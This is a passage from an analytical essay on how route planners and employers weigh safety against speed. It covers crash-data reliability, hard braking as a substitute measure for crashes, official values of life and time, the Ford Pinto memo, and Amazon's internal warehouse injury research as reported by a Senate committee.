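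Location errors can distort the comparison more severely. Skaug and Nojoumian, who built the Ohio router, cite a review by Ahmed and colleagues for an audit that found the wrong location on almost 27% of police crash reports. The audit did not cover Ohio, and they did not check the coordinates in their Ohio data. Imprialou and Quddus cite a similar figure, 33.5% of 8,550 crashes in another database. Recording a crash on the next segment of the same road does little damage, since a route usually includes both segments, but recording it on a parallel road does more. If a motorway carries 50,000 vehicles a day and the service road beside it carries 500, moving one crash from the motorway to the service road raises the service road's crash rate by a hundred times as much as it lowers the motorway's.

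Recorded crash times are often rounded. If they were exact, 20% would fall on a minute ending in 0 or 5. Imprialou and Quddus found shares of 66.4% in the British database, 42.4% for fatal crashes in the United States and 83% for fatal crashes in Australia. On a Greek toll road where cameras helped establish the time, the share was only 27.8%. An error of a few minutes makes little difference to a model that works in whole hours, like the one for Minneapolis. It matters more to a model that predicts crashes from the traffic just before them, because a traffic jam caused by a crash can appear in the data as a cause of that crash.

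Records of severity are unreliable too. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* (Burdett, Bill and Noyce, 2022) compared police reports from 520 agencies in Wisconsin with the victims' medical data and found that officers had overstated 65% of the injuries they coded as serious. The share ranged from 45% to 90% between agencies, and a uniform federal definition introduced in 2017 made no significant difference. Records also understate severity. Imprialou and Quddus cite a study in which 15% of crashes recorded as slight turned out to be life-threatening. A router could still compare roads correctly if every agency overstated injuries equally, but because the agencies differ so much, a road can look more dangerous just because a different agency records its crashes.

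Traffic records have gaps as well. Only 30% of the 418,329 segments in Ohio's road inventory had a traffic count. Skaug and Nojoumian estimated the rest with a model that did well overall (R² = 0.92) but was much less accurate on small roads than on large ones. The typical error was about 12% on interstates and 81% on township roads. An 81% error on this measure is roughly equivalent to estimating 240 vehicles a day on a road that carries 100, which would make the road's crash rate look less than half its true value.

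The digital map the router used contains many roads and paths missing from the state's inventory, and about 95% of it needed the filled-in risk values described earlier. Matching the two sources created further errors. The published table of risk values covers 12,097 footpaths and three flights of steps, presumably because the program matched them to roads they cross or run beside. A van router will not use the steps, but the same procedure assigned crash rates to the roads.

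Travel time has almost none of these problems. A navigation service has to follow the vehicle to give directions, so it can record how long each trip took without extra effort. It doesn't need a police officer or a traffic counter, and slow trips are as likely to enter the data as fast ones. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dataset that covers 637 billion passages of a phone over a road segment. A service with that much data can check its predicted arrival times against the real ones every day, but it has no comparable way to check a predicted crash probability.

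### Hard braking as a substitute

Because crashes are rare, surrogate safety measures track more frequent events, such as hard braking. In the 1960s, researchers proposed counting traffic conflicts, such as near-collisions at a junction. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who recorded these conflicts by hand. Phones and connected cars later made it possible to record similar events on every road with enough users.

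A 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a collaboration between Google and Virginia Tech, tested hard braking as a surrogate for crashes. It used wheel speeds from cars connected to Android Auto and counted each time a car slowed at more than 3 metres per second squared (about 11 km/h every second). In 2022, Liu and colleagues had used a stricter threshold of 5 metres per second squared. They trained a model to recognize hard braking from phone data alone, and found that road segments with more hard braking tended to have more crashes in California, Chicago, Washington, New York and Seattle.

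Hard braking is roughly 300 to 4,000 times as common as crashes, depending on the state and the type of road, based on average rates published by Li and colleagues. Suppose the delivery company's vans brake hard on 1 trip in 100, which is 1,000 times as often as they crash. Detecting a 10% fall in hard braking would then take about 148,000 trips per group, instead of the 149 million needed to detect the same fall in crashes, and the company could finish the test in a month.

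Li and colleagues also found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes. The braking data came from September 2025 alone, and the study counted segments with crashes month by month over several years, so the ratio seems to compare one month of braking with one month of crashes. Over ten years, many more segments would have crashes.

To test whether the two go together, the researchers used negative binomial regression, a standard method for crash counts. It models the expected number of crashes on a segment as

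exposure × exp(β₀ + β₁ × log(braking rate) + other road features)

where exposure is the vehicle miles driven there over the years of crash data. The other features include the type of road, the number of lanes and whether there is a ramp. A simpler method, Poisson regression, assumes that crash counts vary around their expected value only as much as pure chance would make them. Real counts vary more, because roads differ in ways that the data don't capture, and the negative binomial version adds a parameter for the extra variation.

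The coefficient β₁ was positive and statistically significant in both states, at 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Segments with more hard braking therefore had higher crash rates, even among roads with similar features. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a segment with twice the braking rate has a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. By comparison, a ramp on a California segment is associated with a crash rate about 3.5 times as high. The researchers suggest that traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the gap between the states. Whatever the cause, a company can't use one state's coefficient to route drivers in the other.

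The relation between hard braking and crashes also differs by road type. In California, cars brake hard about ten times as often per mile on local roads as on controlled-access highways, but the crash rate on local roads is only about 1.5 times as high. A router that treated crashes as proportional to hard braking would greatly exaggerate how much safer highways are. To estimate crashes from braking, it would need a separate conversion for each road type.

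The study describes a merge of Highways 101 and 880 in the San Francisco Bay Area where the hard-braking rate is more than 70 times the average for California freeways and a crash has occurred about every six weeks for a decade. Arora and Li argue that the braking data identified this place without the decade of crash reports needed to confirm the risk statistically. A decade seems longer than necessary, since a single year of reports would have shown eight or nine crashes. Braking data is more useful on quieter roads, where crashes take years to accumulate, but those roads also produce less of it. Segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with the lowest positive rates, probably because too few cars that Google could observe had driven on them.

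### What the association supports

Li and colleagues compared existing roads rather than rerouting drivers and counting the crashes, so their results don't show that avoiding hard braking prevents crashes. Arora and Li say the aim was to determine whether frequent hard braking "causally links" to a high crash rate, but a regression on existing roads cannot establish that. The study also compares braking from one recent month with crashes from earlier years. It can detect only lasting causes, such as a badly designed merge, and would miss the effect of roadworks that ended in 2022.

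How much this matters depends on the use. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work by Guo, note that a surrogate can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A router can use hard braking as a measure of risk even if hard braking doesn't cause crashes. If a bad merge causes both, a van can avoid both by taking another road, provided that the other road is safer and stays so with the extra traffic. A company that rewarded its drivers for braking hard less often would be assuming that the change in braking itself reduces crashes. But braking hard is often how a driver avoids a crash, and a driver with a bonus at stake might brake too gently or too late. Arora and Li draw no conclusions about driving behaviour apart from location.

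The difficulty of measuring crashes better explains why a small delivery company that tests its router for a week would leave risk out of its objective than why Google did. Google had a usable surrogate for crashes by May 2021 and still used it only as a tie-breaker. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed adding braking rates to the cost function that a router minimizes, which would weigh them against travel time.

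The gap between Virginia and California suggests that it is still uncertain how many crashes to expect per hard-braking event, and Google could reply that nobody knew in 2021. That uncertainty is a reason to choose a cautious weight rather than none. Better data might not have led Google to choose one, since warehouse operators had good data on their workers' injuries and still did not act on it.

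## Putting a price on harm and deciding who pays

A router with good crash estimates still needs a weight to trade crashes against travel time, and choosing one puts a price on harm. If an hour of travel is worth $20 and an average crash costs $100,000, the router should add up to 5,000 hours of driving to prevent one crash. Engineers can take these prices from transport departments, which publish them and use them to decide which roads to build and which safety rules to adopt.

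### Official prices for deaths, injuries and time

The value of a statistical life is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. This value is not what any particular person's life is worth, or what someone would accept to die. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives the current US figure as $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes rose. People already trade small risks for money, and the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives job choices and consumer purchases as examples.

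FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, values a critical injury at 0.593 of a statistical life, a serious one at 0.105 and a minor one at 0.003. The agency then adds medical bills, lost productivity, legal costs, property damage and the congestion a crash causes. In 2023 dollars, a large-truck crash costs $15.2 million if someone dies, $327,000 if someone is injured but nobody dies, and $49,000 if nobody is hurt.

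USDOT (2024) recommended the table's values for all road vehicles. The British figures come from Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which gives them at 2023 prices despite its title.

| Harm | United States (2023 dollars) | Great Britain (2023 pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| One death | $13,200,000 | £2,411,659 |
| Fatal crash | $14,806,000 | £2,718,861 |
| Injury crash | $329,500 | £311,098 if serious, £31,132 if slight |
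| Damage-only crash | $9,500 | £2,880 |

Britain values a death at about $3 million at 2023 exchange rates, less than a quarter of the American figure. Both governments base their figures on what people would pay to reduce risk. Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* explains that the British values also cover pain, grief and suffering, which make up about two thirds of the cost of a fatal collision. The two countries have no agreed price, but an engineer in either one can look up an official figure.

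The financial costs of a death are much lower than its official value. *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries*, from the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, counts lost wages and productivity, medical and administrative expenses, vehicle damage and employers' uninsured costs. These came to $2.05 million per death in 2024, about 15% of that year's official value. An analyst who counted only these costs would therefore set the price of a death far too low.

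USDOT also puts a price on time, partly because safety rules sometimes slow travel, as its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, uses $21.80 per person-hour and 1.52 people per car, so an hour of travel time for one car is worth about $33. The slides value preventing a death at $13.7 million, in 2024 dollars. That equals the value of about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of one person's time.

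One example in the slides is a $50 million rail project that includes a bridge to replace a level crossing. Seven people have died at the crossing in ten years, and trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. The bridge would prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million a year and delays valued at $403,155 a year. With future amounts discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are 1.4 times the cost. An analyst who counted only the time saved would put the benefits at about 6% of the cost and reject the bridge.

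Severity weights also bring back the problem of rare events. Skaug and Nojoumian list a fatal crash at $11,295,400 and a damage-only crash at $11,900 in 2016 dollars, a ratio of about 950 to 1. A single death on a quiet road can therefore make that road look worse than a junction with hundreds of minor collisions, even if the death happened by chance. One remedy is for a router to give the worst categories the same price. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, publishes an average of $4.1 million for fatal and incapacitating crashes together, which a router could use for both. However, pooling hides real differences between roads. For road-safety grants, USDOT's *SS4A FY26 IG Project Area Crash Data* (2026) keeps the categories separate and counts one death as 10.5 incapacitating injuries.

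### What the Minneapolis detours are worth

A detour pays if the harm it prevents is worth more than the time it takes. The crash cost at which the two are equal is

break-even cost = value of the extra time / reduction in crash probability.

In the example from Krumm and Horvitz, the compromise route takes 30 seconds longer than the fastest and lowers the crash probability from 13.8 to 9.1 per million trips. If time is worth $20 an hour, the extra 30 seconds cost about 17 cents. Dividing that by the 4.7-in-a-million reduction in crash probability shows that the detour is worth taking if an average crash costs more than about $35,000. On average, the safest route adds 9.4 minutes and prevents 4.3 crashes per million trips, so it is worth taking only if a crash costs more than about $730,000.

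The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the official value of time for an average car. The third row covers only the second part of the example, from the compromise route to the safest one.

| Detour | Extra time | Crashes avoided per million trips | Break-even at $20 an hour | Break-even at official values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest to compromise | 30 seconds | 4.7 | $35,000 | $59,000 |
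| Fastest to safest, average of 100 trips | 9.4 minutes | 4.3 | $730,000 | $1.2 million |
| Compromise to safest, example trip | About 5.4 minutes | About 2.2 | $810,000 | $1.3 million |

The Minneapolis data did not record severity, so the calculation uses NCDOT's average cost across all crashes, $141,000 in 2024 dollars. At that price, the compromise prevents 66 cents of harm per trip for 28 cents of time, while the average safest route prevents 61 cents of harm for $5.18 of time. The short detour is therefore worth taking at official prices, but the long one is not. These prices give a weight of about 1.8 minutes per dollar in the earlier notation, close to the 2 used for the delivery van.

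North Carolina's average includes crashes on fast rural roads, so a crash on a Minneapolis street is probably less severe. With the US crash values in the earlier table, the short detour would still be worthwhile if about 15% of crashes injured someone, even if none were fatal. Even if every crash injured someone, the long detour would be worthwhile only if about one in 17 also killed someone.

Including other costs narrows the margin. USDOT puts the cost of running a car at 56 cents a mile. Adding that cost, with the extra distance driven at 25 miles an hour, raises the break-even for the short detour to about $84,000. If traffic lights also turn the 30 seconds into a minute, the break-even reaches about $142,000, and the detour is no longer clearly worthwhile. The reduction in crashes is probably overestimated too, for reasons given earlier.

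### Why a company might not write the price down

Some customers would object to any trade of safety for time. About 37% of the drivers in the Flügel experiment always chose the safest option. Taken literally, their answers imply an infinite weight on risk, which makes an average weight for the whole group meaningless. But some of these drivers may have a limit that the experiment didn't reach. A driver who would accept ten extra minutes for safety but not an hour will always choose the safest option if the longest detour on offer is ten minutes. Still, a company that announces how many extra minutes it will accept to avoid a crash can expect many people to dislike the idea, whatever number it chooses.

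A written price on harm can also become evidence. The best-known case is a 1973 memo by two Ford engineers, Ernest Grush and Carol Saunby, about fuel leaks in rollovers. They estimated that preventing the leaks would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137 million, and would avoid 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit was only $49.5 million.

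Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) presented the memorandum as Ford's reason for not fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car whose tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memorandum for NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, which was considering a rule on rollovers. It covered vehicles from every manufacturer and did not deal with rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure and consisted mostly of lost earnings. Today's official value, adjusted for consumer prices, is about nine times as high and would have reversed the result, so the fault lay more in the price put on a life than in comparing costs with benefits.

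The memorandum also mattered less in court than its fame suggests. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Pinto as a boy, and the judge reduced it to $3.5 million. According to Schwartz, the judge had kept the memorandum out of evidence. But the jury heard how little a safer fuel system would have cost per car, and the appeal court condemned Ford for balancing lives against profits. Later evidence from mock jurors suggests that this reaction is common. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi found that they tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety measure. Using a higher value of life in the analysis did not protect the company and could even raise the award.

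Leaving the price out doesn't remove the legal risk. American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A lawyer could apply that test to the Minneapolis compromise by comparing the public figures of 28 cents and 66 cents, whether or not the company ever had.

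Labelling a route "safest" also carries legal risk. A Utah court ruled in 2011 that Google owed no duty of care to Lauren Rosenberg, who was hit by a car while following Google's walking directions along a highway. That ruling gives some reassurance to companies that offer ordinary directions, but a court could treat an explicit promise of safety differently.

The public anger at Ford, the Grimshaw verdict and Viscusi's experiments are documented, but it is conjecture that any company left crash risk out of a router for fear of a similar case. Finding out would take internal documents or testimony. Google's behaviour only partly fits this conjecture, since the company made a safety claim when it announced its hard-braking feature.

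### Who bears the cost of a crash

A driver who takes a faster, riskier road saves time, but other people may share the injuries, damage and traffic delays of a crash. The part that falls on others is an external cost. USDOT tells grant applicants to treat only about 10% of crash costs as external for cars and other light vehicles, and about 17% for large trucks. The truck figure comes from a 1997 federal study.

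Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic found much larger effects in *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2006), comparing insurance costs across states and years as traffic became denser. In California, a typical additional driver raised other drivers' total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, while in states with little traffic the effect was small. The effect can be so large partly because a two-car collision needs both cars, so each driver adds to the other's risk by being there, whoever is at fault. The official percentages are national figures and may not show how much the external cost depends on traffic, which matters for a router that works mostly in cities.

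External costs do not explain why a private driver would refuse the 30-second compromise. At a crash cost of $141,000, a driver who cared only about people in the car would still gain from it unless more than about 58% of the cost fell on others. External costs can explain a delivery company's refusal. At $30 an hour, the 30 seconds cost the company 25 cents, and it breaks even only if it bears at least $53,000 of an average crash, or 38% of the full cost. If insurance, the driver and strangers bear more than 62%, the company saves money by taking the faster road, although everyone together loses 41 cents a trip. Insurance premiums that rise after a crash shift some of the cost back to the company, and some rules require companies to count risk regardless of who pays.

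A navigation company bears hardly any of the cost of a crash. It doesn't pay for its users' lost time either, but users notice when they arrive late and can switch to another app. Almost none of them could tell that their routes had become 34% safer.

### Should drivers choose the weight?

Skaug and Nojoumian, like Krumm and Horvitz, would let users balance safety against travel time. Sohrabi criticizes this approach as potentially unfair to other people on the road.

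The case for letting people choose is that time is worth more to some people than to others, and more on some trips. USDOT values personal travel at $19.40 an hour and business travel at $33.50, in 2023 dollars. With a single weight, a tourist and someone rushing to a hospital would get the same route. Choice also lets the people in the 37% have the route they want without imposing it on everyone else.

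Sohrabi's objection is correct in principle, since a driver who considers only personal risk will give too little weight to crashes. But it applies more strongly to a router that offers only the fastest route, which gives no weight to anyone's risk. Even a selfish driver with good information would often choose a road that is also safer for others. The exception is a road that is safer for the driver but more dangerous for others, such as a slow residential street with children crossing. A safety score based only on injuries to people in cars would rate such a street as safe, so the score has to count injuries to pedestrians and cyclists before a user can make a fair choice.

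Even if users choose the route, the company still has to decide how to present the options. It can accurately describe the compromise route as "34% safer" or as preventing one crash in about 213,000 trips, but the first description will persuade far more drivers to accept an extra 30 seconds. Many users will also accept whichever route the app selects first. A sensible default would price crashes at their full cost, including harm to others, and let drivers ask for more safety. Sohrabi's objection matters most in deciding whether drivers should also be free to ask for less.

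The argument for letting users choose the weight on risk is weakest when the user is an employee. A company can require a van driver to follow its route, and the driver then bears part of the risk without any say in the weight.

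## Warehouse pace and worker injuries

Like van drivers, warehouse workers have little say in how their employer trades speed against safety. But their employer often has much better data than a delivery company, because scanners record the items each worker handles and a large company has enough injuries to analyse. Amazon analysed its own injuries, and a US Senate committee published some of the results in December 2024. The published results show what managers did when their own staff linked the pace of work to injuries. An economic model from 1991 helps explain why speed and care compete.

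### Paying for speed when nobody can measure care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In a warehouse, speed is easy to measure, while care, such as bending at the knees or getting help with a heavy box, is not.

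The worker's pay in the model is

pay = fixed wage + *b* × measured speed,

where *b* is the bonus for each unit of speed. The worker chooses an amount of speed, *s*, and of care, *c*, by comparing the bonus with the cost of the effort. The best *b* makes the value of the speed and care, minus the cost of the effort, as large as possible.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of speed is worth $30 a shift, a unit of care prevents $60 of expected harm, and the worker's effort costs

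5*s*² + 5*c*² + 5*sc* − 60*s* − 60*c* dollars.

The last two terms mean that the worker will do some work even without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume. The *sc* term makes each unit of care take more effort at a higher speed. The worker's best choice is *s* = 4 + 2*b*/15 and *c* = 6 − *s*/2, so the worker gives up one unit of care for every two units of added speed.

| Bonus per unit of speed | Speed | Care | Value of speed | Value of care | Extra cost of effort | Total |
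|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $120 | $240 | $0 | $360 |
| $15 | 6 | 3 | $180 | $180 | $15 | $345 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $240 | $120 | $60 | $300 |

The fixed wage gives the highest total. A $30 bonus pays the worker the full value of the speed and doubles that speed, but it lowers the combined total by $60 per shift. An employer who left care out of the calculation would get totals of $120, $165 and $180, and would choose the $30 bonus.

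The general formula for the best bonus, when care cannot be measured, is

*b* = (value of speed − *k* × value of care) / (1 + *N*).

Here *k* is the care lost for each extra unit of speed, which is ½ in the example. *N* allows for errors in measuring speed, which make the worker's pay uncertain, and is zero in the example. The best bonus is therefore 30 − ½ × 60 = 0. An employer who bears only a third of the cost of injuries would value a unit of care at $20 instead of $60 and pay a bonus of $20 (30 − ½ × 20), although a fixed wage would be better once the workers' losses are counted.

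Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best, however accurately the employer measures speed, if workers can shift their attention freely between speed and care and the job is worthless when done with no care. Any bonus for speed would draw all the workers' attention away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks; only the second method is possible when nobody can measure care.

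Unlike in the model, the pressure in Amazon's warehouses comes from discipline. In roles such as picking, where workers take items from shelves, the company automatically sends write-ups to the slowest workers, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal. This penalty for slowness, like a delivery rider's deadline, has much the same effect as a bonus for speed. Workers also have their own reasons to avoid injury, but they can get a write-up within a week, while a back injury may take months to develop.

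### What Project Soteria found

Most of the public information about Amazon's research comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. It describes Project Soteria, which Amazon started in 2020 to find out why the injury rate at its warehouses had fallen 40% from 2019 levels in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

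The Soteria team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and tested which of 42 variables had contributed to the fall in injuries. Injuries were most strongly correlated with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. Amazon had paused these write-ups in March 2020, and the team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries.

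Flexible time, meaning paid or unpaid time off that workers can take without fear of losing their jobs, also seemed to help. For an average full-time employee, 15 more hours of it reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. If spread over the 28 weeks, those hours were little more than 1% of a full-time schedule, so working fewer hours would explain hardly any of the reduction.

The team called this a causal analysis, but some of its findings have other possible explanations. A worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury. The pause in write-ups is better evidence because it covered everyone regardless of health. But Amazon also stopped monitoring work rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off that month, just as the pandemic was changing much else. The estimates for time off also don't quite agree. The team expected that cutting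 unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25%, while the 15% figure implies a rise of about 16%. Still, the evidence was good enough to justify a trial.

In the model, the pause reduced *b*, the reward for speed. The team recommended that Amazon keep the pause while the research continued and test more flexible time at a limited number of sites. Leadership rejected both recommendations. According to the team's August 2020 report, leadership wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery.

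The team then proposed sending write-ups to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it resumed write-ups in October 2020. It also wrote up only workers who were below half the expected rate, which would have limited the pressure on everyone else. Amazon later returned to 5%, and the Senate HELP Committee did not know whether it had kept the half-rate condition.

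### From an objective to a constraint

Leadership was right to consider productivity, since a warehouse could eliminate injuries by shipping nothing. Managers need to know how much a safety measure would reduce productivity, but these managers asked the team for measures that would not reduce it at all, rather than for a comparison of lost productivity with harm prevented. Taken literally, that request rules out a measure that halves injuries if it slows the work by 1%.

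The August 2020 report treated the work rate as the objective and the likelihood of injury as a constraint. It looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping that likelihood below a threshold.

| Version | Objective | Constraint | Would it accept a measure that reduces both injuries and output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria's original aim | Minimize injuries | None stated | Yes |
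| Leadership's request | Minimize injuries | No loss of productivity | No |
| August 2020 analysis | Maximize work rate | Injuries below a threshold | Only if the threshold requires it |
| Full risk term | Maximize value of output minus cost of injuries | None | If the harm prevented is worth more than the lost output |

For pickers in robotics warehouses, where robots bring the shelves to the worker, the analysis proposed raising the pace from 282 to 341 items an hour, a 21% increase, with no rise in injuries. This would have required Amazon to increase unpaid time off more than sevenfold, fill every position and issue many more write-ups. The last condition contradicts the same report's finding that write-ups are associated with more injuries. The optimizer may have exploited a weakness in the model. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

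The choice of formula also determines who benefits when the work becomes safer. Suppose a warehouse has 6 injuries a year per 100 workers at 300 picks an hour, injuries rise in proportion to the rate, and new workstations reduce injuries by 20% at any rate. If the company keeps the rate at 300, injuries fall to 4.8. If it maximizes the rate with a limit of 6 injuries, it raises the rate to 375 and injuries return to 6, so the company gets the whole improvement as extra speed. With a full risk term, it would raise the rate only as long as the extra output was worth more than the extra harm.

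### Job rotation and a limit on picks

Soteria also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different role. Musculoskeletal disorders, injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons that often come from repetition, fell by 50%. The average picking rate fell at first from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start.

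If these results held elsewhere, Amazon could greatly reduce injuries while losing very little output. But a single warehouse may have few such injuries in three months, so part of the drop could be due to chance. Amazon considered testing rotation at eight more sites in 2022. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that the company made this program permanent, although Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

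Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied how many picks a worker's lower back could tolerate. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. The average picker made 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by an estimated 19.1%.

Elderwand's limit of 216 picks an hour is far below the 341 that Soteria had proposed for the same role. Elderwand based its limit on keeping the load on the back within a recommended level. Soteria's figure was based on how fast people could work without raising the injury rate above its existing level, a constraint that allows all the injuries that already happen to continue.

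The 19.1% estimate looks doubtful. It equals the percentage by which the limit would reduce average picks, so the team may have assumed that injuries fall in proportion to picks. Elderwand also found that each additional 100 picks raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce a picker's risk by only 3% or 4%.

Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts to handle the same orders under the limit. If risk is proportional to picks, each picker is safer but total injuries stay the same. If the lower estimate is right, total injuries rise by almost a fifth. The limit reduces total injuries only if risk rises more than proportionally with picks. The rotation pilot suggests that it might, since injuries halved when pickers gave up a quarter or more of their picking time. Amazon would have needed to determine how risk changes with picks to set a weight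 on injuries.

In Elderwand's planned trial, software that already prompted workers to take 30-second breaks would also stop assigning items to anyone working above the pace limit. The team proposed a small "pre-pilot" and judged its success by how much it disrupted operations. They acknowledged that the sample would be too small to confirm any effect on injuries, a problem the five-day router test also had.

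Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the pre-pilot had shown the tool to be ineffective. An Amazon witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled the work. That is a reason to limit picks another way, such as by lowering the expected rate, but it is not evidence about whether fewer picks would prevent back injuries. Amazon kept the voluntary 30-second breaks although, according to an internal document, they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal disorders.

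### The second team and Amazon's reply

In 2022, Soteria proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot arrived at a worker's station. The head of workplace health and safety had already asked Core AI, a team of Amazon economists, engineers and scientists, to review Soteria's work. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at little more than half the rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be less skilled and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

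Core AI was right to worry about differences between workers, but those differences also weaken its own comparison. An experienced picker might have a yearly injury risk of 2% at 200 items an hour and 3% at 250, while a new one has 5% at 100 and 6% at 150. The experienced picker is faster and safer, but raising the pace would still increase the risk for both. Core AI also acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so some people may have been slow because they were already injured. And it had no data on the rates Amazon expected of workers, which are what the company controls.

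With enough stations, Amazon could have separated these explanations by adding the gap at some, chosen at random, and comparing injuries there with injuries at the rest. Core AI recommended against a pilot of the gaps, and Amazon dropped it. The company instead tested more frequent safety meetings for workers in their first six months. It concluded that the meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders. Amazon was therefore willing to run an experiment on injuries when the measure took little working time.

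Amazon rejected the committee's account, calling Soteria an outdated and inaccurate paper that it had never used. It said the company's economists had found the method flawed. In ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, spokesperson Kelly Nantel presented the dispute as ordinary research practice, in which one team looked for a causal link and another found that the results weren't valid. Amazon's claim that it never used Soteria is hard to reconcile with the 3% threshold it introduced two months after Soteria proposed it, unless the company chose that figure for other reasons.

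Amazon's main argument is that injuries fell while delivery got faster. From 2019 to 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and the rate of injuries that caused workers to miss at least one day of work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster delivery to products stored closer to customers and fewer steps along the way, rather than to people working harder. It also lists safety improvements, including adjustable workstations and software that directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which it says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

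These figures are good evidence that Amazon's warehouses became safer. They don't show whether a higher hourly rate causes injuries, because delivery can get faster without anyone picking faster, and other improvements can outweigh the effect of pace. The two sides also disagree about the level of risk. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers a comparison with warehouses of employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because its own warehouses average 1,400 workers each.

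Amazon also says its performance expectations reflect what the team at each site already achieves, so most workers can meet them. But a standard based on colleagues' output can rise without any manager raising it. If the slowest workers speed up to avoid a write-up, others become the slowest and have to speed up too.

The committee's evidence has serious limits. Majority staff wrote the report, and they had only eight internal Amazon documents about the research. They had no internal messages and didn't have Soteria's first report, so they reconstructed the original recommendations from a later one. They couldn't check either team's statistics. Amazon dismissed the workers' accounts as unverified anecdotes from a tiny fraction of its staff and called the report one-sided.

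The order of events is clearer than the statistics. Amazon's leadership rejected the first recommendations in 2020, citing productivity. Core AI's criticisms came two years later, so they cannot have been the reason. Managers may have had private doubts about the study, but none appear in the documents. Amazon had measured pace, time off and injuries for 423,000 people, so a lack of data does not explain the decision. These measurements gave the company an estimate of the trade-off, but adding a risk term to its objective still required someone with authority to accept some loss of output in return for fewer injuries. A data team usually cannot make that decision on its own.

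### Courts, regulators and quota laws

Washington State's labor department issued four citations covering three Amazon sites, alleging that the pace of work was dangerous. A judge vacated them in July 2024 after weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria. According to Amazon, the judge found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous (Insurance Journal, 2024). The state's appeals board upheld the decision that October, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*, and the labor department planned to appeal to a higher court. The ruling weakens the committee's claim that Amazon knew of a direct relationship between speed and injuries, though it does not prove that the pace is safe. The committee mentioned the ruling only in a footnote.

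The US Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* announced citations in January 2023 for ergonomic hazards in Florida, Illinois and New York. More citations followed, and ten cases were heading for trial when the department and Amazon settled in December 2024, so regulators never got a ruling. Amazon agreed to assess ergonomic risks every year, put feasible controls in place and pay $145,000, which is less than half the official US cost of one injury crash on the road. The department's list of measures already in use at some sites included job rotation but no limit on the pace of work. The agreement lasts two years, so it should expire around the end of 2026.

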